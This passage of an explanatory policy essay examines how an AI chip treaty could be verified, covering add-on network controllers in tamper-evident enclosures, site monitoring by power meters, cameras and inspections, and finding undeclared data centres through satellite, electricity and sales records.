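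The controller can restrict only traffic that passes through it. In an NVL72 rack, 72 GPUs exchange data over Nvidia's own faster links, which bypass the controller, so it can't restrict work that fits inside one rack. The gap could be much larger with Huawei's newest systems, which can link 8,192 accelerators at high speed, equivalent to about 4,000 H100s. If those links also bypass the controller, it couldn't restrict the accelerators from training a model together.

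An owner could also remove the new controller and put an ordinary one back. To prevent that, Petrie and Aarne would put the equipment in a secure enclosure that either shows evidence of tampering or responds to it by disabling the accelerators. Because nobody should open the enclosure for repairs, they suggest including spare accelerators. Spares are easier to include in an NVL72 than in a system like Google's, where chips are connected in a grid and one failure disrupts the routes between others.

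The number of spares could be large. At the failure rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3.1, a rack of 72 GPUs would have about eight GPU-related failures a year. If a restart fixed three-quarters of these failures, the rack would still lose about ten GPUs in five years.

Added hardware would be ready sooner than a new die because it doesn't have to wait for the next chip design or for owners to replace old chips, which Petrie and Aarne estimate could take nearly eight years. A new controller would have to be designed and would need its own factory, but installing it could be fairly quick. If it took 15 minutes per accelerator, 2,500 technicians could equip the 20 million accelerators shipped by late 2025 in about a year. Fitting enclosures would take longer, especially around liquid-cooled racks.

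Added hardware lets the regulator act faster, but it is less secure than a circuit built into the die. Removing a circuit from the die takes laboratory equipment and thousands of precise edits, while an attacker who gets inside the enclosure can remove a network controller with ordinary tools. Added hardware therefore depends much more on inspectors being able to return. It is better suited to a state that wants to prove its good conduct than to one that might expel the inspectors.

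A plug-in management module, which some servers use to monitor their power and other conditions, would be even easier to replace. But the accelerators' data doesn't flow through it, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings.

Petrie and Aarne guess that an acceptable cost increase would be 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with high-level political support. For a $30,000 H100, 5 per cent is $1,500 and 20 per cent is $6,000. $1,500 might pay for a controller, but probably not also for the chip's share of an enclosure with sensors and a battery.

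### Monitoring the building

A power meter works the same way whether TSMC or SMIC made the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an arrangement in which every accelerator covered by a treaty is at a monitored site. Inspectors have continuing access, tamper-proof cameras record what happens to the chips, and instruments measure the site's power use and network traffic. Inspectors can also rerun some of the operator's declared work and compare the results.

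A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, so an operator who claimed the chips were idle couldn't hide a large training run from a meter on the supply. Network measurements could show whether the site was exchanging a lot of data with other sites, as it might if the operator had divided a forbidden run between them. It is much harder to tell from outside whether a busy chip is doing permitted or forbidden work. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether such measurements can cover every case.

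If inspectors can't settle the question, they can require the operator to switch the chips off and verify that they stay off. This is reliable, but Barnett points out that the state would lose the economic benefit of running AI models as well as the ability to train them. A government would probably agree much more readily to switch off some of its chips than all of them.

Moving chips to fewer sites would reduce the number of inspectors needed and let the operator cut the power to many chips from one place. Most AI computing power is already in relatively few large data centres, so the work would mainly be moving smaller clusters. States might refuse to include accelerators at military sites, and Barnett warns that rivals could not then confirm how many chips those sites held.

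Inspectors also need to check that the chips they see work. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes how smugglers can pass an audit by showing replica servers that don't work while the real ones operate elsewhere. Switching on a random sample would expose the replicas, and fingerprinting could show whether the GPUs are the registered ones. Rehman argues that visits should be random or at very short notice, because the Chip Security Act's "periodic" audits would give owners time to move equipment. Video inspections are cheaper, but an owner could stage them or generate the footage with AI.

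A treaty could also ban large AI clusters outside monitored data centres, as in the plan Barnett analyses. An undeclared site would then be a violation regardless of who made its chips. Restricting the supply of high-bandwidth memory could limit accelerator production at foundries outside the scheme, at least while Chinese memory production stays small.

### Finding sites that nobody has declared

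None of this monitoring helps at a site that inspectors don't know about. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the most useful sign for recognising a data centre from outside, if its owner made no effort to hide it, is its cooling equipment.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
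| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-metre container |

They conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

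Electricity records can help locate chips that lack the feature, because data centres use a large and nearly constant amount of power, but so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and some other factories. Worldwide, an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres are above 10 megawatts, few enough to investigate individually. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary commercial customers each use at least as much electricity as the smallest of these.

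Sales records can show how many chips remain to be found. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million accelerators to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 per cent of the total to particular large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since the missing chips may not all be in one place. They are likely to include smuggled chips, which often have no reliable records.

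Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can confidently rule out a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner actively hides it, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal. Whether a hidden site of that size matters depends on the rule it would break, and the four treaty proposals they compare prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

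Suppose each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic. A site with 10,000 of them could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ operations in three days and a limit of 10²⁵ in a month. It would need eight years to exceed 10²⁷, but a site with 100,000 could do so in less than ten months. Satellite searches are therefore a poor safeguard for the lower limits but a reasonable one for the highest, provided that nobody can hide a very large site.

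More computing power will also fit below the detection limit over time. If chips keep getting 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, a 10-megawatt site could hold the equivalent of about 27,000 H100s after three years. Better algorithms would let its owner do more with the same computing power.

If inspectors can track every new accelerator from the factory to a monitored site, they need to find hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins. But a foundry outside the agreement could keep supplying undeclared sites, so inspectors would have to keep searching for as long as it made accelerators.
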